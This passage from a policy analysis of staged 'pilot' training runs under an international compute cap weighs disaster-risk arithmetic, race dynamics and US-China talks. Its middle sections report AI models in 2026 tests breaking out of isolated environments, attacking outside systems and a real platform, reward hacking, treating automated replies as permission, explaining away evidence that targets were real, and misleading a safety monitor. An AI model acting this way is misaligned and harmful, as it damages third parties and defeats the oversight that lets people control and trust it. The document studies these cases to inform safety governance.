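The model leaves out another weakness of a long queue. The fifth developer would start 24 months after the first. If algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, as in the estimate cited earlier, the fifth developer would get just over six times as much from the same compute. By 2025, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's safety framework called for new evaluations at every doubling of effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. The last run in the queue would exceed all three,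 so developers would learn little about it from the first model's pass. Followers who wait six months would have about 1.6 times the pilot's effective compute, which is below all three thresholds.

### Other hazards, and too much trust in a pass

A pilot does much less to reduce run-specific hazards. If there is no shared hazard and each run has its own 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, five parallel runs carry a risk of 4.9 per cent, and a pilot followed by five runs carries 5.9 per cent. With both kinds of hazard present, the parallel step carries 11.3 per cent and the pilot arrangement 9.0 per cent, partly because followers who stop over a shared hazard also avoid their own. The pilot arrangement remains safer until the run-specific risk reaches almost 5 per cent per run. How far real hazards are shared has to be established from evidence, not from the model.

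A pass does not prove that a level is safe, either. In the example, the probability that a shared hazard exists falls from 10 per cent before the pilot to 2.6 per cent after a pilot that causes no disaster and passes its examination. If the examiners would find only 30 per cent of hazards, it falls only to 5.9 per cent. The followers would see the same certificate in both cases, and nobody would know the true value of d.

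Followers who trust the certificate could become less careful. Suppose a pass raises the probability that a shared hazard strikes each of their runs from 0.2 to 0.4. With a good examination (d = 0.7), the overall risk rises from 3.6 to 4.2 per cent, and the pilot is still much safer than a parallel step. With a poor one (d = 0.3), the risk reaches 7.2 per cent, and the pilot is no safer than having all five developers train at once.

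It would do more damage if the followers became careless about their own methods. In the example with both kinds of hazard, if the pilot's pass made followers less careful and each one's run-specific risk doubled from 1 to 2 per cent, the total risk under the pilot arrangement would rise from 9.0 to 13.2 per cent, compared with 11.3 per cent for the parallel step. The gate after the followers' training would not prevent these disasters, because they happen before it. An agreement could reduce the temptation to be careless by requiring every follower to take the same precautions as the pilot and examiners to publish what they did not test.

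### Whether supervision makes the pilot safer

So far we have assumed that the pilot is as dangerous as any other run. There is little evidence that international supervision would make it safer, though that is its purpose. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a related case, in which the US government brings all AGI development into one project under its control. She warns that an insufficiently cautious project could do more damage to national security than the status quo. She does not say whether such a project would be a good idea, but recommends safety features for it based on interviews with experts.

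Several of these features would suit a pilot. Either technical staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause. At fixed checkpoints, the project would have to present positive evidence that it was safe to continue, and a team separate from the people managing the risks would estimate the chance of catastrophe. A board with legal authority could refuse to let a new model be trained. Staff would have to report worrying abilities well before they reached the level that required a pause. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a channel like CRITIC, a US government system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

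Pauses and checkpoints should lower h for the pilot, and better reporting should raise d. If supervision halved the pilot's h to 0.1, the total risk would fall from 3.6 to 2.8 per cent. If a badly managed project doubled it to 0.4, the total would be 5.2 per cent, still lower than for a parallel step. With d at 0.7, the pilot could be almost three times as dangerous as an ordinary run before the total risk matched that of a parallel step. But a project that was careless in training would probably also be careless in testing. With the pilot's h at 0.4 and d at 0.3, the total risk is 6.8 per cent, which is no longer lower than for a parallel step.

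Parallel runs can also be supervised. If inspectors could halve h in all five, the risk of a parallel step would fall from 6.7 to 4.1 per cent, which is most of the reduction an unsupervised pilot achieves, and nobody would have to wait. But states would need enough competent inspectors for five runs at once, whereas a pilot lets them put their best inspectors on one.

### If a level is unsafe for companies

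Some critics of MAGIC, the consortium that alone could train above the cap, reject its exemption. They argue that the cap exists because nobody knows how to build more powerful AI safely, whoever owns the computers. In their view, if states can be sure that a level is safe, they will want to train there themselves, and if they can't be sure, it isn't safe for a consortium either, however strong its security. The critics also think a ban without exceptions is easier to defend in public than a rule that lets a supposedly more responsible group proceed. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* likewise offers language for governments that want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

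The objection also applies to a pilot run, although the pilot's privilege is temporary. In the model, the objection is correct when h is 1, because a single consortium run then carries a 10 per cent risk, the same as five companies training at once. It is also correct when q is 0, because there is then no reason to make anyone wait. But the objection treats safety as a matter of yes or no, and between these extremes the number of runs matters. With h at 0.2, one consortium run carries a 2.0 per cent risk and five company runs carry a 6.7 per cent risk. A level can therefore be too dangerous for five simultaneous attempts but still worth one, if a single attempt is likely to show whether the danger exists.

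Supervision can weaken the objection even for a hazard that would occur in every company run. If h were 1 for the followers but supervision reduced it to 0.5 for the pilot, the total risk would be 6.5 per cent instead of 10 per cent. Critics would answer that no security can contain a model that can outwit its overseers. This is plausible for superintelligence, and a pilot would be a poor way to approach that level. It is less convincing for a threefold rise in compute above a level that examiners already know well. The strength of the objection therefore depends at least as much on how large the step is as on who builds the model.

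The objection's strongest point is that states could also leave the cap unchanged. A run that never takes place has no risk in this model, although progress below the cap would bring dangers of its own. In the example, the pilot and its followers add 3.6 percentage points of risk compared with leaving the cap unchanged, but they carry 3.1 points less risk than a parallel step.

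## How much does one developer's run reveal about another's?

A pilot run protects the developers who follow only if their models would have had the same hazard as the pilot's. The evidence partly supports that assumption. Models from competing companies tend to fail in the same ways, but at very different rates. Much of the difference arises in the later stages of training, which a compute figure does not describe.

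### What equal compute leaves open

Two developers who each spend 3e27 FLOP can produce quite different models, because each chooses its own training data and a hazard can depend on what it leaves out. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of biological models was an effective safeguard, though later fine-tuning might undo it. A pilot model trained on filtered data would reveal little about a follower's model trained on unfiltered data.

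Models can also differ in architecture, the way they arrange their calculations. Some architectures use every parameter for each word and others use only a fraction, so the same number of operations can train models of very different sizes. After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards successful attempts. Developers build their own sets of tasks, called environments, and decide how much compute to use on them.

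Two further differences fall outside a cap on training: the tools a finished model has, such as a web browser, and the computing it can use while it works. Tools can let a model do more, and extra computing can let it reason for longer and try more approaches. AISI has found that raising the limit on this computing changes how capable an agent appears and how hard a task it can solve. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two versions of OpenAI's Astra took over a simulated company network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models ran without their safeguards, and the network had no human defenders. The median run took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, so examiners who stopped each run after a few hours would probably have recorded mostly failures. A follower that allows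 more computing than the pilot's examiners did could likewise discover abilities they never saw.

### Why the pilot has to finish its training

Stopping the pilot after pre-training would save time and computing, but it would leave out reinforcement learning, the stage in which some of the most worrying behaviour develops. A model with only pre-training continues a text. Reinforcement learning teaches it to pursue a task through many steps, and if the scoring is flawed, the model can learn to get round obstacles it should respect.

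An experiment by Anthropic separates the effects of pre-training and reinforcement learning unusually well. The company took Claude Mythos 5 midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it in two ways. One branch became the released model. The other included more "alignment environments", such as tasks that reward a model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic then measured biased reasoning, its term for interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The average was about 5.2 at the branching point, 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the other branch. Both branches had the same pre-training, so it cannot explain the gap between them.

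Later training can also create a hazard. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's agents made in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of the eight production models Anthropic tested attacked the simulated platform. Anthropic also deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encourage reward hacking, meaning getting a high score without doing the task properly. That variant attacked the platform in 38 per cent of runs. If a follower's training environments were flawed and the pilot's were sound, the follower's model could develop a danger that the pilot's never had.

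Stopping a run early could also cause false alarms. In Claude Opus 5, the biased-reasoning score fell from about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to 1.7 late in it. Examiners who saw only the early version might have delayed the developers due to follow over a problem that further training would have reduced.

A short examination may miss some behaviours, even in a finished model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before it used its Mythos Preview model widely in-house, but the most concerning behaviours appeared only later, in monitored internal use. The pilot's examination should therefore include a period in which the model does long tasks under close monitoring. The two months in the five-developer example leave room for this, but not much. By comparison,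 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has an initial eight weeks to investigate four incidents involving Anthropic's models.

### Shared mistakes

Studies of ordinary errors give some reason to expect hazards found in one developer's model to appear in another's. Models from different companies pick the same wrong answer more often than they would if their errors were independent, according to earlier research cited in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), so counting providers overstates how varied a group of models is. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), which evaluates more than 350 models, documents this pattern.

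Different models make similar mistakes when they write software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

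Comparing models two at a time can understate how often all of them fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed on the same 17, or 5.2 per cent. Based on the similarity between pairs of models, the expected share was about 2.3 per cent. But 17 problems are few, the study did not find the same excess outside mathematics, and mistakes in the answer key could produce the same result.

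*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasting errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Correlations between the models' errors range from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures could all help explain this. But the figures probably overstate the similarity, because all three models' errors are measured against the same outcomes. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, even those working independently.

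Different developers' models may become more alike at the frontier. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025), cited in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, finds that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. Greater similarity would make a pilot's results more relevant to the followers. But it would weaken the examination if the examiners used AI models to search the enormous records that tests produce, because a judge similar to the pilot's model could have the same blind spots.

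Anthropic had a related problem with a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8. In the most worrying of the four incidents, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because that model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

### Three companies and one testing firm

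The incidents of 2026 are closer than wrong answers to what a pilot is meant to reveal, because they involved dangerous actions. During cybersecurity tests, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta entered the systems of outside organisations. OpenAI (2026) confirms that one of its models exploited a real website during a test by the firm Irregular, but describes this as separate from the Hugging Face attack, which began in one of OpenAI's own evaluations. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* therefore wrongly counts the Hugging Face attack among three incidents that it traces to Irregular.

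| Developer | Who provided the test | How the models reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | OpenAI | They broke out of an isolated environment |
| OpenAI (a real website) | Irregular | Misconfiguration |
| Anthropic (four incidents) | Irregular | Misconfiguration |
| Meta | Irregular | Misconfiguration, according to press reports |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI | AISI allowed access on purpose |

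Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) names Irregular as the partner in its first three incidents, and Anthropic later found a fourth in the same environment. OpenAI says Irregular had communicated about related incidents at other laboratories, which also came from that environment. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta's model was also undergoing a test with Irregular.

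The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that Anthropic's four incidents were one problem in the testing supply chain, not four independent model failures. That is right about the internet access, but the models' conduct also mattered. Anthropic first described its cases as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. One faulty environment thus exposed a similar weakness in models that different developers had trained separately.

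The incidents also show that one developer's disclosure can prompt another to check its own runs. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had found three incidents. Anthropic's earliest case dates from January 2026, but the company did not find it until August. If an incident in a pilot run went undetected for as long, the pilot would provide no warning for seven months.

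Remedies may transfer from one model to another less well than warnings do. Anthropic replayed parts of the incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company. The model took some action against the company in about 69 per cent of the unaltered replays. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23 per cent, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Mythos 5 failed differently. It kept describing real systems as a simulation, and in replays it stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous. Developers following Anthropic could not assume that a remedy that worked for one model would work for the other.

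### How far the models differ

AISI's *Incident Report* allows the most direct comparison between companies. In July 2026 the institute ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access without explicitly telling them how they could use it, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs a faulty prompt also made the task look unsolvable by legitimate means.

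AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. If the runs had been independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large between Mythos 5 and Sol about one time in fifty. But most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained activity, and some agents used material that others had left online. According to OpenAI, Sol used such material in one of its two actions. The counts therefore suggest a real difference between the models but don't show how large it is.

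A later AISI test took place entirely in simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI tested Astra before its release and without its cyber filters. Astra often asked for permission and sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval. AISI's main reservation is that a model may behave differently when there are signs of a simulation. All three models come from OpenAI, so the test reveals little about differences between companies. It does show how much can change between generations, since anyone who relied on GPT-5.5's result would have expected no attacks from the later models.

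OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. Given difficult or impossible tasks and no production safeguards, Sol went beyond the permitted targets in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI designed this test around what it learned from the Hugging Face attack, so it may have corrected the failures it knew about while others remained. If Astra had been a pilot run, it would have passed this test and failed the other.

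Anthropic's models differ from one another just as much. The company tested eight of them in two sets of simulations. One was a hacking exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. The other consisted of programming and data tasks that required breaking out of a closed test environment.

| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to break out |
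|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic expects the rates in the hacking exercise to be higher than a fixed test would give, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models also rank differently in the two columns. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 look almost identical in the hacking exercise, but only Opus 5 tried to break out in the other tasks.

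Models from different companies show the same weaknesses to different degrees. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in AISI's cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat at least occasionally, by doing something prohibited or out of scope. OpenAI's Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. AISI has also found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested, although the expert effort needed to get past them differed fortyfold between two models released six months apart. A pilot is therefore a more reliable guide to which problems later developers should look for than to how often those problems will occur.

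### Clearing a level or clearing a method

An agreement has to specify what other developers may do once the pilot passes. It could let them train at the pilot's compute level by any method, or only with the same kind of data, architecture and post-training. The proposals discussed earlier don't address this choice, so the case for each rule has to rest on the evidence about models and on the five-developer example.

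Clearing a level of compute is simpler and faster. Followers keep their own methods, and inspectors only have to check the amount of compute. But a pass also covers hazards that the pilot never had. Suppose Mythos 5.1 had been the pilot. It made no attempts to break out, so a follower would have been cleared even if its model behaved like Mythos 5, which tried to break out in 59 per cent of runs. If Mythos 5 had been the pilot, a bad result might have held up a developer about to produce a model like Mythos 5.1. Anthropic doesn't publish the compute behind either model, so the pair only illustrates how a single result could mislead in either direction.

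Clearing only the method used in the pilot follows the evidence more closely, but it takes longer. If three of the five developers use the pilot's method and the other two each have their own, the three can start in month 6. If supervisors can handle only one pilot at a time, the second method is piloted in months 6 to 12 and the third in months 12 to 18. The last developer then trains and passes its examination by month 24 instead of month 12. This takes eight runs instead of six, and total compute rises from 1.8e28 to 2.4e28 FLOP. If all five developers had their own methods, the first pilot would clear none of them.

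Developers could avoid the delay by copying the pilot's method, and most probably would. This would make the pilot's results more relevant to their runs, but it would also reduce the variety of methods in use. If the examiners had missed a hazard in the pilot's method, every developer who copied it would probably share that hazard. The rule would also discourage developers from trying a safer method, because they would have to wait for another pilot. Inspectors could enforce the rule only if they knew each follower's method in detail, which companies would be reluctant to reveal.

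Deciding when a method has changed would also be hard. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version with a few early alignment environments and one without them. Its evaluations at the time showed only a small difference, within the usual variation between runs. The company released the version without the environments, which employees found much more usable, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. If such a change counted as a new method under the rule, hardly any follower would qualify, since developers regularly add, repair and remove environments. If it didn't count, the two versions of Mythos 5 would have been classed as the same.

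One compromise would clear the level for training but require each follower to repeat the pilot's tests on its own model before giving that model internet access or long unsupervised tasks. The 2026 incidents happened during testing, so an examination at the end would have come too late. The repeated tests would need a secure environment, as the cases at Irregular show. They might take each follower a few weeks, far less time than another pilot. States could still require a new pilot for large departures from the pilot's design, such as an unfamiliar architecture.

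The pilot could also cover more than one method. Its supervisors could save the model after pre-training and train several branches from it, much as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, using a different developer's approach to post-training in each. They would need to pre-train only once, though the branches would still take a lot of compute if reinforcement learning made up a large share of the total. The branches would show how much post-training alone can change a model at the new level, but they could not reveal hazards that come from another developer's architecture or pre-training data.

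## Would waiting slow the race between developers and states?

If only the pilot may train at a new level, no developer can get there first by shortening its safety tests. This is the best argument that a waiting period would slow the race. But developers could still compete for influence over the pilot, for chips and for better training methods, and all of them would have a reason to start training at the new level on the day the wait ends. How much a wait would slow the race depends on how much of this competition remains.

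### Why racing makes developers careless

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a contest in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

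Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But one time in n it would have won anyway, and in those cases it has only added risk. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if this figure exceeds 1. The table applies the paper's formulas with μ set to 2, which means that the largest possible difference in capability counts for twice as much as giving up all precautions.

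| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

The direction of the effects matters more than these chances of disaster, which are not forecasts because the model assumes that a team without precautions always causes a disaster. More teams, more enmity and, surprisingly, more knowledge make the race more dangerous. However, extra teams lower the danger if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and reckless team is then unlikely to win.

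In this model, a pilot leaves only one team at the new level. That team has nobody to beat, so it gains nothing by cutting its precautions. In month 6 of the five-developer example, however, there are five teams again. If developers were racing to be first in the world, the pilot team has already won and the followers have less reason to hurry. If each developer mainly wants to beat particular rivals, the pilot only delays the race by half a year. A pilot that halved the enmity among five followers would lower the risk in the table from 67 per cent to about 45 per cent.

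A parallel step can also weaken the race, but not end it. In the example, examiners clear all five models together in month 6, so a developer that finishes training a month early cannot sell its model any sooner. It could still use the model in its own research.

A pilot has another advantage when developers disagree about what is safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the "unilateralist's curse" to AI: if each of several actors can go ahead alone, the least cautious one decides the outcome for everyone, even when all are trying to act responsibly. It cites a 2020 study that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. With a pilot, the parties would decide together whether anyone should enter the new level.

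### What rivals know about one another

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend the model by adding luck to a race between two states. They use "decisiveness" to mean how strongly victory depends on performance. Suppose two states are equally capable and one lowers its safety level by 0.1. That state wins 52 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 65 per cent at 6, and almost always at 50. Races are usually more dangerous when decisiveness is high, because cutting corners then does more to help a state win.

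Luck also changes the finding about information. States that learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or drastically reduce safety if they find they are close. In the strong-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if decisiveness is above about 6.

Followers may well be in that range. Decisiveness is likely to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and each follower would be repeating what the pilot had just done. The parties would also learn a good deal about one another's chips from inspections. The first atomic bomb shows what can happen when uncertainty falls. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists still published key results. By 1942 the US could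 accurately forecast how much longer the bomb would take. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the US then drastically increased funding for the bomb while spending relatively less on safety.

Keeping the pilot secret would not reliably slow the race. In 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The US responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 such missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Followers who could not see what the pilot's host was learning might overestimate its lead in the same way. It would probably be safer to give every follower the pilot's findings about hazards while inspectors kept each follower's own progress confidential. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make trust harder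 to build.

The case for a pilot is clearer in an extension of the two-state model where both states conduct a risky test, rather than only the winner. Each state then bears all the loss of speed from its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. Where neither state knows its capability and enmity is 0.9, safety under the formula is 45 per cent lower if both states' precautions count equally than if only the winner's count. In a parallel step, both states run risky tests from the first day, whereas a pilot delays this until examiners have looked at one model.

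In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants played rival companies for an average of ten rounds and could develop their technology safely or unsafely. Falling behind drove participants towards unsafe development. This agrees with both models, in which weaker teams take fewer precautions when teams know only their own capability. A pilot whose results reached only its host could leave every other party behind.

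### Who would volunteer to test first

Economists have also studied the opposite problem, in which everyone would prefer somebody else to go first. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, use a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with one familiar arm and one whose payoff is uncertain. Several players face the same machine and learn from one another's results, so each is tempted to let the others try the uncertain arm. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, analyse a version in which the uncertain arm may pay off after a random delay. They find that players experiment too little in every equilibrium in which they respond only to their current beliefs about that arm.

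The numbers used earlier for a shared hazard show how strong this temptation would be if an accident harmed only the developer whose run caused it. A developer that goes first has a 2.0 per cent chance of such an accident. A follower's chance is about 0.5 per cent, because it trains only if the pilot has had no accident and has passed its examination. If an accident would cost the developer $10 billion, waiting is worth about $150 million to it.

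The gain from leading can easily outweigh that. If a six-month lead brings in more than $150 million, the developer does better by going first. By the estimate cited earlier, OpenAI spent several times that amount on operating its latest training run, so companies at the frontier probably value such a lead at more than $150 million. They would also ignore most of the harm to other people, and so would go first more readily than they should. Free-riding becomes a serious problem only if the agreement stops the first runner from keeping or selling its model.

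A well-designed pilot would slow the race, at least until examiners had seen some of the followers' models. By removing the reason to race, it would also remove the reason to volunteer, so states would have to pay for the pilot together. At the estimated cost per operation of OpenAI's run, 3e27 FLOP would cost about $1.5 billion to $3 billion, or $300 million to $600 million for each of five contributors.

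Two results from this literature suggest how to make contributions more attractive. Bolton and Harris find that players experiment more now if they expect others to experiment later, because doing so lets them learn from the others' results sooner. Requiring followers to publish their own test results could have the same effect. Hörner, Klein and Rady, in *Overcoming Freeriding in Bandit Games*, show that players can experiment efficiently when payoffs include continuous random noise. The usual finding that players experiment too little depends on assuming that they ignore how others have behaved. States could use this by taking turns to sponsor pilots and withholding the next pilot's results from any state that refused its turn.

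### Where the competition would go

States would first compete to host the pilot and to fill its senior posts. Even if nobody may use the model, the engineers who train it would learn how to operate several hundred thousand chips together and which methods fail, and they would take that knowledge home. A neutral site would be one answer, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that President Trump said in November 2026 that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. Any American company that helped to build the pilot's data centre would presumably have to do so in the US.

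The second contest would be over chips. The cap limits the total number of operations but not how fast a developer performs them. A follower with twice the chips needed for a four-month run could in principle finish in two months, so buying chips during the wait would give it a lead afterward. Stockpiling would also be cheap, because developers could use the chips to serve paying customers in the meantime. A limit on the number of chips in one run would remove this advantage, and a common clearing date would reduce it.

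Developers would also keep improving their algorithms, and followers might gain more from this than the factor of 1.6 estimated earlier. That estimate comes from a period when developers could also make progress by building larger models. If they moved researchers from larger runs to better methods, the doubling time might fall from nine months to six, and a follower's run of 3e27 FLOP would be equivalent to a 6e27 FLOP run using the pilot's methods. The pilot's results would then be a poorer guide to the followers' models.

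After all this preparation, followers would be ready to start on the first day they are allowed to. Finke's warning about fixed dates applies, although here the date depends on the pilot passing an examination. Followers would still have chips and staff ready in month 6, and any that delayed for extra safety work would fall behind four others. In a parallel step, they would face the same pressure earlier and know less about the hazards.

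### Six months against a lead of seven

Whether a state gains from waiting depends on how far ahead or behind it is. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Trump claimed in September 2026 that the US led by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but he cited no measurement. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by the American broadcaster VOA, says China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. Finke's figure is more useful for comparison with a six-month wait.

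Suppose first that the seven-month lead comes from chips and buildings, so that American developers could train at the new level in month 0 and a Chinese developer only in month 7. A parallel step would preserve that lead. With a pilot, the Americans would start in month 6, and their lead would shrink to one month. If the Chinese developer had the chips and lacked only a data centre, it might close the gap completely, since the fastest construction so far took about four months. But Finke also reports that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre takes 12 months. If the developer needed a centre that size, the wait would be too short for it to catch up this way.

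If the lead comes from better methods, waiting does not reduce it, because both sides continue to improve. Seven months of progress are worth a factor of about 1.7 in compute both before and after the wait. Only the pilot's publications could narrow the gap, and American developers would have good reason to oppose them. So China would tend to prefer a pilot, while the US would tend to prefer a parallel step unless it expected to control the pilot.

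Unlike a parallel step, the wait also tempts each party to gain time by starting early. The table shows how much time a party would gain in the five-developer example.

| What the party does | Training ends in month | Lead over the followers |
|---|---|---|
| Trains secretly from month 0 on chips it already has | 4 | 6 months |
| Builds a data centre in four months, then trains secretly | 8 | 2 months |
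| Gives four months' notice of withdrawal, then trains openly | 8 | 2 months |
| Builds a data centre in 12 months, then trains secretly | 16 | None |
| Waits for the pilot to pass | 10 | None |

The second row is the least realistic, since the party would have to match the fastest known construction without anyone noticing. The first is the main danger, and it might tempt the state that is behind more than the leader, who would only extend an existing lead by cheating. Suppose China's seven-month deficit lies in its methods and it secretly trains a model with 3e27 FLOP. That model would be about as good as an American one trained with 1.75e27. American developers who obeyed the old cap could reach the equivalent of only about 1.6e27 by starting a run just before the end of the wait. China would therefore be ahead of every national developer until the followers finished in month 10.

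A party would break the rule if the expected value of this lead exceeded the expected penalty. With an even chance of discovery, the penalty would have to be worth at least as much as the lead. Finke assumes that the parties could not shut down one another's AI development, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations, which matter more if the parties still gain from trade with one another. This seems a weak deterrent if leaders believe that the first powerful model decides everything. The deterrent is stronger if the pilot's model already exists and all parties share its benefits, because a secret run would then only match that model.

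Sharing can also give a lagging state a reason to hold back. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps the bargain out of self-interest, but if the rewards of leadership are high, this works only for some sizes of the gap between them. A similar trade could support a waiting period if followers received medical or safety research from the pilot while they waited. However, a wait that let a laggard catch up might remove a reason for its restraint. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

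### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and China have begun to talk about AI incidents but have not agreed to slow down. After Trump met Chinese president Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI) and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Followers would need the same rules to learn quickly about an accident in a pilot run.

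Trump ruled out both slowing down and sharing. He said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes" and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The first remark conflicts with any waiting period that binds American companies, and the second conflicts with a pilot whose results reach Chinese competitors.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for pre-release testing of advanced models before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November. Common testing methods would be a first step towards a gate that both countries trusted. However, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.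 China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese state-owned newspaper also reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control.

After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Trump then announced "joint guardrails" on AI, although he had earlier opposed regulation. KJZZ reports that he gave no details of their content, timing or application.

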